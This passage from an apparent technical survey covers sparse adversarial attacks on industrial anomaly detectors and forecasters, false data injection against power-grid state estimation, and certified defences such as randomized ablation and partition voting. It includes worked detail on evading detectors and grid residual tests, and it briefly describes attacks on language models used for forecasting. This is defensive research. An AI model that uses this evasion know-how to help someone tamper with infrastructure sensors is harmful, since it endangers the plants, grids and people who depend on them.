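| GDN, WADI (127 sensors) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, air quality | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Xaviar and Ardakanian report average F1 losses of 50.45% for GDN and 36.07% for TopoGDN. These figures are in percentage points, and the losses are about 57% and 41% of the original scores.

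GDN is fragile even without a targeted attack. Replacing the readings of five random sensors with random values lowered its score by 38 points on average, compared with 50 for BETA. BETA also made smaller changes, since the random values could fall anywhere in a sensor's range. TopoGDN lost only 8 points to random changes but 36 to BETA, which is better evidence that the choice of sensors and values matters.

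The choice of sensors mattered more to BETA's success than the method for changing their readings. The full attack reduced TopoGDN's F1 on SWaT data to 0.44. F1 was 0.68 with a simpler rule for choosing sensors and 0.57 with a simpler method for changing their readings.

The number of neighbours an attacker needs to change varies between datasets. On the air-quality data, changing one neighbour reduced the share of target sensors that GDN classified correctly from 86% to 50%. Changing six reduced it to 25%, close to the 23% reached when the attack could change every sensor except the target. On WADI, changing one neighbour reduced the share only from 90% to 88%, and changing six reduced it to 62%.

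BETA makes the detector miss anomalies and raise false alarms, and both errors lower F1. An attacker trying to conceal a disturbance benefits only from the missed anomalies, so the drop in F1 doesn't show how useful BETA would be for concealment.

### Changing a few series to mislead a forecast

Plants and utilities also use models to forecast quantities such as electricity demand. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who wants to distort the forecast for one series without changing that series' past values. The attacker can change at most κ other series, and can change each value only by a limited amount.

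Two attacks have been compared under a limit of κ changed series. The first computes a dense attack on all the series, then keeps only its changes to the κ series with the largest total change. The second learns which series to change and by how much at the same time, then selects the series partly at random. It respects the limit only on average, so a single attempt may change more than κ series.

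The table shows how much each attack increased the forecasting error of a neural network that predicts ten related series. The error measure, weighted quantile loss, compares the predicted range of outcomes with what happened.

| Series changed (κ) | Electricity, cut down from dense | Electricity, learned selection | Traffic, cut down from dense | Traffic, learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
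| 1 | +20% | +50% | −4% | +6% |
| 3 | +60% | +149% | −6% | −3% |
| 5 | +102% | +214% | +21% | +19% |
| 7 | +134% | +243% | +59% | +55% |

In the electricity tests with up to five series, the attack that learned which series to change did more than twice as much damage as the other attack. This fits the earlier finding that a sparse attacker should plan for the limit from the start, although part of the advantage may come from attempts that exceeded the limit. On the traffic data, changing one to three series had almost no effect with either attack and sometimes made the forecast slightly better. The traffic tests had two target series instead of one, so the results on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

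An attacker also needs to know how the model uses the other series. Liu, Park and colleagues designed false readings for one series using a model that forecasts that series alone, then fed them to the ten-series model. The forecast error for the target rose by only about a third as much as when they used the ten-series model to design the attack.

### Changing a few moments in time

Other attacks limit the number of time steps instead of the number of channels. This suits an attacker who has access to a channel for only a short time. The two limits can differ greatly. For example, changing one sensor for 100 time steps alters as many values as changing 100 sensors for one time step, but it affects only one channel instead of 100.

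The black-box attack nVITA changes only a fixed number of values in a time series before a model forecasts from it. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (2025) trains a second model to imitate nVITA's altered series and reports similar damage to the forecasts with far fewer queries.

Large language models adapted for forecasting are a newer target. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues attack such models without access to their parameters or gradients. Their project page, *Attack LLMs in TS*, also lists the Temporally Sparse Attack, a version limited to a few time steps.

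*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for attacks on these language models that relies on the models' ability to accept series of any length. The detector splits a series into shorter ones, for example by separating the odd and even time steps, and compares the resulting forecasts. The forecasts usually agree if the series is genuine. An attacker's changes are designed to work together on the full series, so splitting it tends to make the forecasts disagree.

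Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, train an anomaly detector together with a second network that looks for the most damaging moments to disturb. The second network produces a mask with one value for each time step, which applies to all the sensors at once:

altered reading = mask × original reading + (1 − mask) × sensor's average

As written, Hojjati and Armanfard's method doesn't represent an attacker who can change only a few time steps. They describe the disturbances as sparse because they penalise the sum of the mask. But in their formula a mask value of 1 leaves a reading unchanged and 0 replaces it, so the penalty favours replacing most of the readings.

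### One reading, many windows

Forecasting models and detectors usually take as input a sliding window of recent readings, so a reading taken at noon appears in many overlapping windows. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks on forecasting models compute a separate perturbation for each window. The noon reading might then be 5.1 in one window and 4.8 in the next. An attacker who falsifies a sensor's output can send only one value for noon, so results from these attacks may overstate what such an attacker can do.

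*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) gives a small example of an attack that avoids this problem. In this particle accelerator study, a classifier uses two sensor signals to predict whether a crystal is correctly aligned with the beam. A single perturbation, computed for one short stretch of a recording, changed the classifier's output from "channeling" to "partial well" as the window passed over that stretch. The test covered only one recording, so it shows that such an attack can work but not how often.

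### Do the attacks survive physical checks?

A false reading that fools one model may still break a known physical rule. SWaT has 23 such rules. One requires a valve to be open 12 seconds after the level in a certain tank is at or below 500 mm.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that such rules easily caught an ordinary gradient attack on a neural detector. They then added a genetic search that changed the reported states of pumps and valves until the readings satisfied the rules. The combined attack got past both the rules and the detector, and reduced the detector's accuracy by about 50% on average on SWaT and WADI.

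However, Jia and colleagues' attacker had full knowledge of the neural detector and could change readings throughout the plant. An attacker who controls only a few channels has fewer ways to satisfy the rules. If they can falsify the tank's level but not the valve's state, the level they report must be consistent with the valve's actual state.

Some checks that seem to capture the plant's physics are easy to satisfy. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested a detector that learns rules from normal data, such as which readings should change when a pump switches on. On BATADAL, replacing the readings of 4 of the 43 channels with their long-term averages reduced recall from 0.47 to 0.0137. When the attacker did this to all the channels, the plant appeared to have stopped, so no event prompted the detector to check its rules. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the detector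 from its published description and could not reproduce its original results on SWaT and WADI, so the original may be harder to fool.

They also tested two detectors that monitor one channel at a time. Sending a constant average value reduced recall from 0.63 to 0.06 on one and from 0.28 to 0 on the other. An attacker needs write access to only one channel to defeat a detector like this, though a person looking at the readings would probably notice that they had stopped changing.

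One detector resisted most of their attacks. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between normal and abnormal data, and compares three sensors at two moments 100 time steps apart. The table shows its recall when the attacker replayed old readings.

| Sensors replayed | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.96 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.77 |
| All 3 | 0.00 |

Sending constant or random values had no effect on this detector. Erba and Tippenhauer then removed parts of it to find out why. When they trained it on all three sensors at a single moment, sending typical constant values reduced recall from 0.99 to 0. When they trained it on one sensor at two moments, every attack succeeded. The detector therefore needed to compare readings both across sensors and over time. These tests used only three sensors from a simulated plant, so they are limited evidence of how well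 the approach would work in a plant with dozens of channels.

### How realistic is the access?

Erba and colleagues also tested their attacks at the real WADI plant. They repeated five disturbances. The detector caught four without concealment, but none when the researchers hid them with the iterative or learning-based attack. The researchers simulated the false readings instead of breaking into the plant's network, and the attacker could change every recorded channel. The test shows that an attacker could compute false readings quickly enough, but it isn't evidence that controlling only a few channels would have been enough.

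Speed can be an obstacle for attackers. On the recorded WADI data, the iterative attack took 0.6 seconds per time step on average, but this varied enough that it would sometimes miss the next reading, which came a second later. The learning-based attack took about five milliseconds.

BETA needs little write access, but the attacker has to know which sensors the detector links together, collect the detector's outputs to train a surrogate, and read the latest data from every sensor before sending false values. Xaviar and Ardakanian argue that an attacker could do this in networks where sensors send their data in batches at slightly different times. Erba and colleagues consider queries to a plant's detector unrealistic, because they could raise the alarm the attacker wants to avoid.

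BETA also assumes that every sensor except the target is equally easy to compromise. Xaviar and Ardakanian acknowledge that the difficulty varies in real networks, and suggest weighing each sensor's influence against the effort needed to compromise it. An operator who protects the target's most influential neighbours as well as the target would force the attacker to use less influential ones.

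## Power-grid meters: how many readings must change together

Simple arithmetic can expose a single false meter reading in a power grid. If meters show 100 megawatts entering a junction and only 60 leaving it, at least one of them is wrong. To avoid detection, an attacker has to change several readings so that they stay consistent with each other, whereas changing a pixel always leaves a valid image.

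The standard check on power-grid meter readings is based on the laws of electricity rather than learned from data like the detectors in water plants, so researchers can calculate how many readings an attacker has to change to evade it.

### Estimating the state of a grid

A bus is a point where power lines meet, such as a substation. Meters send readings to a control centre, which uses them to estimate the voltage angle at each bus. The angle describes the timing of the bus's alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. In the simplest model, the angles determine the flow of power along every line:

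flow from bus i to bus j = (angle of i − angle of j) / reactance of the line

Reactance is a fixed property of the line. Engineers call this linear approximation the DC model. It ignores losses and assumes normal voltages and small angle differences.

A flow meter measures the power on a line. An injection meter measures the net power that enters the grid at a bus, which equals the total flow leaving along the bus's lines. With m readings and n unknown angles, the model is:

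z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of angles and e the list of meter errors. H is a fixed m-by-n matrix whose entries depend on the grid's layout and reactances.

For example, suppose three lines with a reactance of 1 join three buses in a triangle. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is 0, and each line has one flow meter:

- flow from 1 to 2 = −x₂
- flow from 1 to 3 = −x₃
- flow from 2 to 3 = x₂ − x₃

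Two angles determine the three readings, so the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 must equal the flow from 1 to 3. For example, the three flows could be 4, 2 and 6.

### The residual test

Real meters have small errors, so the readings never fit perfectly. The control centre looks for the angles that fit them best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and the readings the estimated angles would produce. If its L2 norm exceeds a threshold τ, the control centre assumes some of the data are bad.

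Suppose the attacker changes one reading, the flow from 1 to 2, raising it from 4 to 7. The readings are now 7, 2 and 6, and the best fit is 6, 1 and 7. The residual is (1, 1, −1), with a length of about 1.73, so the test raises an alarm if τ is lower than that. The residual doesn't show which reading is false, because all three differ from the best fit by the same amount.

If the attacker also raises the 1-to-3 flow reading from 6 to 9, the three readings are 7, 2 and 9. These satisfy the rule, so the residual is zero and there is no alarm.

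### Why some false readings leave the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to construct such attacks for any grid in the DC model. The attacker chooses a false shift c in the angles and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

The new residual is therefore:

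(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual stays the same. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the false readings are the ones the grid would produce if its angles were x + c. In the triangle, the attack that raised two readings by 3 corresponds to c = (−3, −3). Doubling c would double the false changes without changing the residual, so the linear model sets a minimum number of readings that must change but doesn't limit how large the changes can be.

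### Limited access and limited resources

Liu, Ning and Reiter studied attackers with an imposed set of k meters and attackers who can choose any k. With an imposed set, the other m − k readings have to stay unchanged. That gives m − k equations for the n unknowns in c. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, a non-zero solution always exists, so an attack is always possible when:

k ≥ m − n + 1

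The table gives this number for standard IEEE test grids, along with the number of meters that are enough if the attacker can choose which ones.

| Grid | Meters | Unknown angles | Any set of this size allows an attack | Well-chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 27 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| 14 buses | 54 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 30 buses | 112 | 29 | 84 | 4 |
| 118 buses | 490 | 117 | 374 | 4 |
| 300 buses | 1,122 | 299 | 824 | 4 |

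Four meters are enough in every grid because each grid has a bus with only one line. Shifting that bus's angle changes only the flow readings at both ends of the line and the injection readings at the two buses it connects.

Smaller imposed sets than those in the fourth column sometimes work. With a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid. So an attacker with about 340 random meters on the 300-bus grid could fail, even though four well-chosen meters are enough.

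The four-meter attack falsifies whichever angle is easiest. An attacker who wants to falsify a particular angle without changing the others usually needs up to ten meters, and in the 300-bus grid always fewer than 40. If the other angles may change too, 27 meters are enough for any angle in that grid. Falsifying ten angles at once took between 55 and 140 meters.

### The security index

An operator may want to know how hard it is to falsify one particular reading. Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, define the security index of reading k as the smallest number of readings that must change for reading k to change undetected:

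index of reading k = the smallest L0 count of Hc, subject to entry k of Hc not being zero

This is a minimal evasion cost, with each changed reading counting as one unit. With three flow meters on the triangle, the readings change by −c₂, −c₃ and c₂ − c₃. One of these changes can be zero, but if two are zero, so is the third. The index of every reading is therefore 2.

Now add an injection meter at each bus. The table shows how a shift of c₂ and c₃ affects all six readings.

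| Reading | Change | Unchanged only if |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from 1 to 2 | −c₂ | c₂ = 0 |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | −c₃ | c₃ = 0 |
| Flow from 2 to 3 | c₂ − c₃ | c₃ = c₂ |
| Injection at 1 | −c₂ − c₃ | c₃ = −c₂ |
| Injection at 2 | 2c₂ − c₃ | c₃ = 2c₂ |
| Injection at 3 | 2c₃ − c₂ | c₃ = c₂/2 |

Any two of these conditions force both c₂ and c₃ to be zero. A nonzero shift therefore leaves at most one reading unchanged, and the index of every reading is 5. For example, c = (1, 0) changes every reading except the flow from 1 to 3.

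Both indices equal m − n + 1, so choosing the meters gives the attacker no advantage in this tiny grid. Choosing them helps in large grids because most meters are far from any given bus, and their readings don't change when its angle shifts.

Extra meters don't always raise the index much. Sandberg and colleagues give an example with four buses and five meters, where the indices are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The reading with an index of 1 is the only one that depends on a certain bus, so no other reading can be used to check it, and the attacker can falsify it without changing any others. For one of the readings with an index of 2, the attacker has to change only two readings, even though its estimate draws on four of the five.

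Sandberg and colleagues also define an index that is quick to compute, based on the attack's L1 size (the sum of the absolute changes to the readings). On the 14-bus grid, attacking readings with more redundancy required larger total changes, but not necessarily changes to more readings.

### When the index is easy to compute

*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2012) proves that the index is NP-hard to compute in general but can be computed efficiently if every line and bus has a meter.

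Suppose the attacker divides the grid into two parts and shifts every angle in one part by the same amount. Flows within each part depend only on differences in angle, so they stay the same. The attack changes only the flows on lines between the parts and the injections at the ends of those lines, so its L0 count is the number of meters that measure these flows and injections.

Hendrickx and colleagues prove that in a fully metered grid, no attack needs fewer changes than the best attack of this kind. The index of a flow reading is therefore the lowest count among the divisions that put the two ends of the line in different parts. In the triangle, separating bus 1 from the other two cuts two lines and affects the injections at all three buses, which again gives 5.

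This is a version of the minimum-cut problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Standard algorithms count only the lines they cut. To include injection meters as well, Hendrickx and colleagues replace each bus with three linked points, so that changing the bus's injection meter counts as cutting a link. Their method found all the indices for the 118-bus grid in 0.18 seconds and for a Polish grid with 2,383 buses in 29 seconds.

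When some meters are missing, the same method can overestimate the index. For example, if the triangle has only its three injection meters, shifting one part of the grid by a single amount always changes all three readings, but c = (1, 2) changes only two. *Sparse Attack Construction and State Estimation in the Smart Grid* (Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues, 2015) uses another approximation, replacing the L0 count with the L1 norm. As with images, a small L1 norm doesn't guarantee the fewest changes.

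Hendrickx and colleagues' method can also assign each meter its own attack cost. The answer is still exact as long as a bus's injection meter costs no more to attack than the meters on any single line connected to that bus. But the method adds up costs meter by meter, so it can't assign one cost to a whole substation.

### Choosing which meters to protect

A low index identifies a reading that is easy to falsify, which helps an operator decide where to add protection such as encryption. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) extends the index to grids that already have protected meters by requiring those meters' entries in Hc to be zero. In the triangle with six meters, protecting one meter leaves only one undetected attack pattern, which changes all five other readings. Protecting any two meters makes an undetected attack impossible.

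*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) gives the general condition for securing an angle. Protecting a set of meters secures it if and only if those meters alone determine the angle. If they do, any false shift in the angle would have to change a protected reading. If they don't, two states exist that differ in the angle but agree on every protected reading, and the attacker can use the difference between the two states as c.

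Securing all n angles therefore takes at least n protected meters, or 299 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus grid. An operator who can't afford that may want to secure the most important buses first. Bi and Zhang show that finding the smallest set of meters that would secure those buses is NP-hard. They treat it as a variant of the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the network of least total weight that connects certain points, possibly through others. Here, the network has to connect the important buses to the reference bus. On the 300-bus grid, an exact solution could take days, while their approximate method took seconds and gave nearly optimal results in simulations.

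Bi and Zhang warn that if an operator protects the meters in a random order, attackers may still be able to falsify many angles during a long installation.

### Attacks that risk an alarm

The security index assumes that the attacker must avoid an alarm. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) describes an attacker who triggers one on purpose. After an alarm, the control centre removes the readings that seem faulty, and the attacker chooses false readings that cause the centre to remove genuine ones instead. This takes at most half as many false readings as an undetected attack. In the triangle with three flow meters, one false reading could be enough, because the genuine readings look just as suspicious as the false one.

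*Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) proves that the index, the number of meters an attacker must tamper with, stays the same when the attacker can block readings as well as falsify them. Combining the two helps the attacker only if blocking a reading takes fewer resources than falsifying it.

An attack that passes the residual test could still look suspicious, because the test doesn't consider how likely a state is. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, assume that the operator has a statistical model of normal readings. Their attacker adds random noise to k readings and chooses its distribution to minimise:

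I + λD

I is the mutual information between the readings and the true state, or how much the readings reveal about the grid, so a lower value means more damage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the distribution of the readings, so a lower value makes detection harder. The weight λ is at least 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on avoiding detection.

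If the attacker can change only one reading, the best choice is the one that the other readings predict least accurately. Ye and colleagues' formula for the variance v of the added noise can be written as:

v(v + σ²) = s(s + σ²) / λ

Here σ² is the variance of ordinary meter errors, and s is the variance in the true value that the other readings don't explain. When λ is 1, v equals s, so the noise is as large as this unexplained variation. A larger λ makes the noise smaller.

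To change more than one reading, Ye and colleagues use a greedy method that adds one meter at a time. On the 30-bus grid, the damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of meters. The chance of detection also grew, and it jumped suddenly at a critical number of meters. That number was the same whether λ was 2 or 30, which suggests that it depends on the layout of the grid. When λ was 2, the attacker could not reduce the chance of detection to 1%, even with very few meters.

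The noise in this attack is independent at each meter, so attackers at different sites don't need to communicate. A later paper, *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2022), also considers noise that is correlated across meters. Correlated noise gave a better balance of damage and stealth, but the attacker had to coordinate the sites.

Operators can also check how readings change over time. According to *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), four false readings on the 14-bus grid can defeat a test that considers each moment separately. The paper proposes a test that also uses the grid's dynamics. This test would detect any set of false readings, provided that one angle measurement was secure and the attacker didn't disturb the grid itself.

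### The non-linear model

The DC model is only an approximation. In the full AC model, which also covers voltages and reactive power, the flow depends on the sine of the difference in angle. With normal voltages, no losses and a reactance of 1, the active power flow is:

flow from bus i to bus j = sin(angle of i − angle of j)

Widening the difference by 0.3 radians increases this flow by 0.30 if the difference starts at 0, but by only 0.24 if it starts at 0.5. The linear model predicts 0.3 in both cases. Sandberg and colleagues point out that large changes based on the linear model may therefore trigger an alarm.

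To leave the residual unchanged in the AC model, the attacker has to add:

a = h(false state) − h(current state)

The function h gives the readings for any state. In the linear model, the difference between the readings for the false state and the current state is Hc, whatever the current state is. In the AC model, the difference depends on the current state, so the attacker also has to know that state, at least in the part of the grid under attack. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes this as an advantage for the operator that disappears if the attacker knows the estimated state.

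Iranpour and Narimani (2024), in *Designing Sparse AC False Data Injection Attack*, look for sparse attacks in this model. They limit the false changes to one zone and keep the voltages at its boundary fixed, so that readings outside the zone still fit. A yes-or-no variable for each bus in the zone records whether its voltage readings change, and they minimise the number of changed buses. The problem combines these variables with non-linear equations, which makes it much harder to solve than a minimum cut.

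In a test on a 57-bus grid, an attack made one line appear to carry three times its actual flow. The non-sparse version changed the voltage readings at 16 of the 21 buses in the zone. The sparse version changes them at fewer buses, but the full L0 count is higher than the number of buses because the flow and injection readings around them must also change.

### Knowledge of the grid and learned detectors

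The linear theory assumes that the attacker knows H, and therefore the grid's layout and reactances. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that companies usually keep this information secret, but warn against relying on that secrecy. The attacker doesn't have to read every meter, because each false reading is the true one plus a fixed amount. "Blind" attacks don't start with a model of the grid, and *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) examines their limits.

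Some newer attacks use neural networks to generate false readings. Takiddin (2026) warns in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* that studies can exaggerate an attack's reach if they ignore readings the attacker can't change.

Generated readings may also fit together too well. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, found that neural networks tend to remove the small errors that real meters make. This can make the residual unusually low, but the standard test flags only residuals that are too high. A rule they trained on the size of the residual kept an average F1 score above 0.98 on four test grids, even after the grid's layout changed. A detector trained on the raw readings failed after such changes.

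This rule would not catch the original attack in the linear model. Adding Hc to genuine readings preserves their meter errors, so the residual is neither too high nor too low. A neural network that rewrites only a few readings might also be harder to detect with this rule, since the other readings would keep their normal errors.

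## Defences and guarantees against a few changed inputs

The operator of a fully metered power grid can calculate exactly how many readings an attacker must falsify. Defenders of large neural networks cannot calculate the equivalent number of inputs, so they work with an upper and a lower bound on it. An attack that succeeds by changing 31 pixels shows that the minimum is at most 31, while a certificate that covers eight pixels shows that it is at least nine.

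*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a classifier for handwritten digits with a median guarantee of 8 changed pixels, while the median successful attack changed 31. The smallest successful attack on a typical image therefore changes between 9 and 31 of its 784 pixels. Part of this gap may come from the attack. Levine and Feizi used only Pointwise, which restores pixels greedily, and a stronger search might have needed fewer than 31.

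### Voting on random fragments of an image

Their defence, randomized ablation, classifies many copies of an image that each show only a few of its pixels:

1. Choose e pixels at random and mark all the others as missing.
2. Classify what is left with a base classifier trained on such fragments.
3. Repeat thousands of times and return the most common label.

Suppose an attacker changes k of the image's d pixels. A copy can get a different label only if it keeps at least one of the changed pixels. The chance of this is:

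Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e)

Here C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from n, so the fraction is the share of copies that avoid every changed pixel. Those copies look exactly the same before and after the attack, and the base classifier gives them the same label. The attack can therefore change at most a share Δ of the votes. If p is the label's share of the votes on the original image, the label is safe when:

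p − Δ > 1/2

If an image has ten pixels and each copy keeps two, there are 45 possible pairs. Each pixel is in 9 of them, so changing one pixel affects 9 pairs and Δ is 0.2. If 80% of the pairs lead to the label "cat", at least 60% still do after the change. Changing two pixels affects 17 pairs, so Δ rises to 0.38 and the guaranteed share falls to 42%, which is less than half. The certificate therefore covers only one changed pixel, whatever its new colour.

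Real images have far too many possible fragments to check them all, so Levine and Feizi estimated p from 10,000 sampled fragments per image. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence. When each copy of a digit keeps 45 pixels, certifying the prediction against eight changed pixels requires about 88% of the votes.

Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate but makes each copy more likely to include a changed pixel. The table shows this trade-off. The last column is the number of changed pixels that the certificate covers for at least half of the test images, counting misclassified images as failures.

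| Data | Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

Ordinary networks of the same type reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, so the guarantee costs a lot of accuracy on photographs.

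Missing pixels must also be marked as missing in the base classifier's input. Levine and Feizi gave them a code that no real colour uses. Another method replaced them with random colours, which the classifier can't distinguish from real ones. Its median certificate on MNIST covered four pixels, compared with eight for Levine and Feizi's method.

### A tighter certificate from the same votes

Requiring more than half of the votes can reject a safe label when the other votes are split. In the ten-pixel example, suppose "cat" gets 60% of the votes and four other labels get 10% each. Changing one pixel could reduce "cat" to 40%, which fails the majority test. But no other label could rise above 30%, so "cat" would still win. The label is safe whenever its lead over the runner-up is greater than 2Δ.

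Levine and Feizi knew of this version but used the majority test, because estimating the shares of all the labels at once can introduce more error. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a better method for estimating the shares together. This raised the percentage of images with a correct label certified against five changed pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

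They also derived a slightly larger certificate from the fact that a true vote share must be a whole number of fragments divided by the total, but the difference was negligible in practice. More importantly, they proved that the certificate can't be improved using vote shares alone. For any larger number of changed pixels, some base classifier with the same vote shares would lose the label or end in a tie. A stronger guarantee has to use more information about the base classifier or a different kind of vote.

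### Giving each group of features one vote

Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partition aggregation uses a different kind of vote. It divides the features into separate groups and trains one small model on each group, and each model votes for a label. Changing a feature can affect only the model that uses it, so an attacker who changes k features can change at most k votes.

Each spoiled vote can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certificate is therefore half the lead, rounded down. For example, if 115 models cast 71 votes for "cat" and 40 for "dog", the lead is 31 and the certificate covers 15 changed features. After 15 changes, "cat" would still lead by at least 56 to 55. (When the lead is even, the outcome may depend on how the method breaks ties.)

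The four models that voted for other labels do not count towards this lead. A second version adds a run-off in which every model votes between the top two labels. The attacker then has to reverse the result of the run-off or keep the winner out of it, and the certificate is based on whichever takes fewer changes.

The table shows the median number of changed features that each method can certify robustness against. The last two datasets are tabular. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature in one, or within 15% of the true house price in the other.

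| Data | Features | Ablation, original | Ablation, Jia and colleagues | Partition voting | Partition voting with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| MNIST | 784 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Weather | 128 | 0 | 1 | 4 | – |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the run-off version had a median guarantee of 13 pixels and an accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 10 pixels and 64.7% for ablation. When both methods had a median of 10, partition voting was 75.0% accurate. Its certificates are certain because they involve no sampling, and each takes about 7 milliseconds to compute, compared with 5 seconds for ablation.

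Partition voting also suits sensor and tabular data better than ablation does. It works with boosted trees, which ablation generally doesn't. Each model trains only on its own features, so an attacker who already controlled a sensor when the training data were collected can still corrupt only one vote.

The way the defender groups the features affects how many inputs can be certified. In images, neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model pixels spread evenly across the picture. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of certified images by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups. In a plant, it might be better to put all the channels from one controller in the same group. An attacker who takes over the controller would then spoil only one vote, however many channels it handles.

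A later method, Box-NN, also gives certificates that hold with certainty. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports that Box-NN gives better certificates than randomized ablation for most numbers of changed pixels on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

### The same idea with decision trees

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) applies partition voting to decision trees. To defend against b changed features, the method splits the features into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each. An attacker can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1 keep their original answers. Repeating this with new random groups gives a larger forest in which most trees still keep their answers.

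This doesn't guarantee a correct result, because some of the unaffected trees may have been wrong already. The table compares a forest designed for five changed features with an ordinary random forest and with one that trains each tree on a random fifth of the features.

| Data | Model | No change | 1 feature changed | 2 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (57 features) | Ordinary forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
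| Spam | Random fifths | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Spam | Partitioned forest | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Wine (13 features) | Ordinary forest | 98% | 87% | 15% |
| Wine | Random fifths | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| Wine | Partitioned forest | 95% | 92% | 79% |

These figures are exact rather than upper or lower bounds. A tree's output can change only when a feature value crosses a threshold, so few changes to one or two features are relevant, and Calzavara and colleagues could test them all.

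For larger budgets, a lower bound on the forest's accuracy can be computed quickly. For each feature, the method counts the trees that classify an input correctly and check that feature on the way to their answer. The bound assumes that the attacker changes the features with the highest counts and makes all of those trees wrong. On breast-cancer data with two changed features, the bound was 87.6% for a forest designed for three changes, close to its exact accuracy of 90.0%.

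### Spreading weight and selecting features

The ordinary spam forest loses 38 points to a single changed feature because too many of its trees depend on the same few features. Linear models have the same weakness. If every input has the same range, changing k inputs lowers the score in proportion to the sum of the k largest weights. For a given total weight, that sum is smallest when all the weights are equal, since the k largest weights can't average less than the overall average. A sparse attacker therefore has to change the most inputs when the weights are equal.

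Removing features can undo this protection, as Zhang and colleagues warned about spam filters. In the earlier linear example with ten equal weights of 1.4, the attacker had to change four inputs to lower the score by 2.4. Suppose five of the inputs repeat information in the other five, so the designer removes them and doubles the remaining weights to 2.8. The detector may be just as accurate on ordinary data, but each change now lowers the score by 1.4 instead of 0.7, so the attacker needs to change only two inputs.

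Redundant features also help partition voting, because they let more models reach the right answer independently. Calzavara and colleagues point out that a model can't stay accurate against b changed features unless it has more than b good ones. Only 15 of the 30 features in their breast-cancer data were informative, which is too few to divide well among 11 groups.

Removing the features that an attacker can change most easily helps defend a model. Kireev and colleagues' Twitter-bot detectors lost almost no accuracy without such features, and a phishing detector could avoid the cost floor in the same way. Removing uninformative features may also help a defence that combines models by vote, since each wrong vote cancels out a correct one.

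### Training on sparse attacks

Adversarial training provides no guarantee but usually reduces accuracy less. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model and trains it on the altered images. Zhong and Liu did this with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD in two methods, sAT and sTRADES. sAT trains only on the altered images, while sTRADES uses a loss that balances accuracy on the original images against giving the same answer after the attack.

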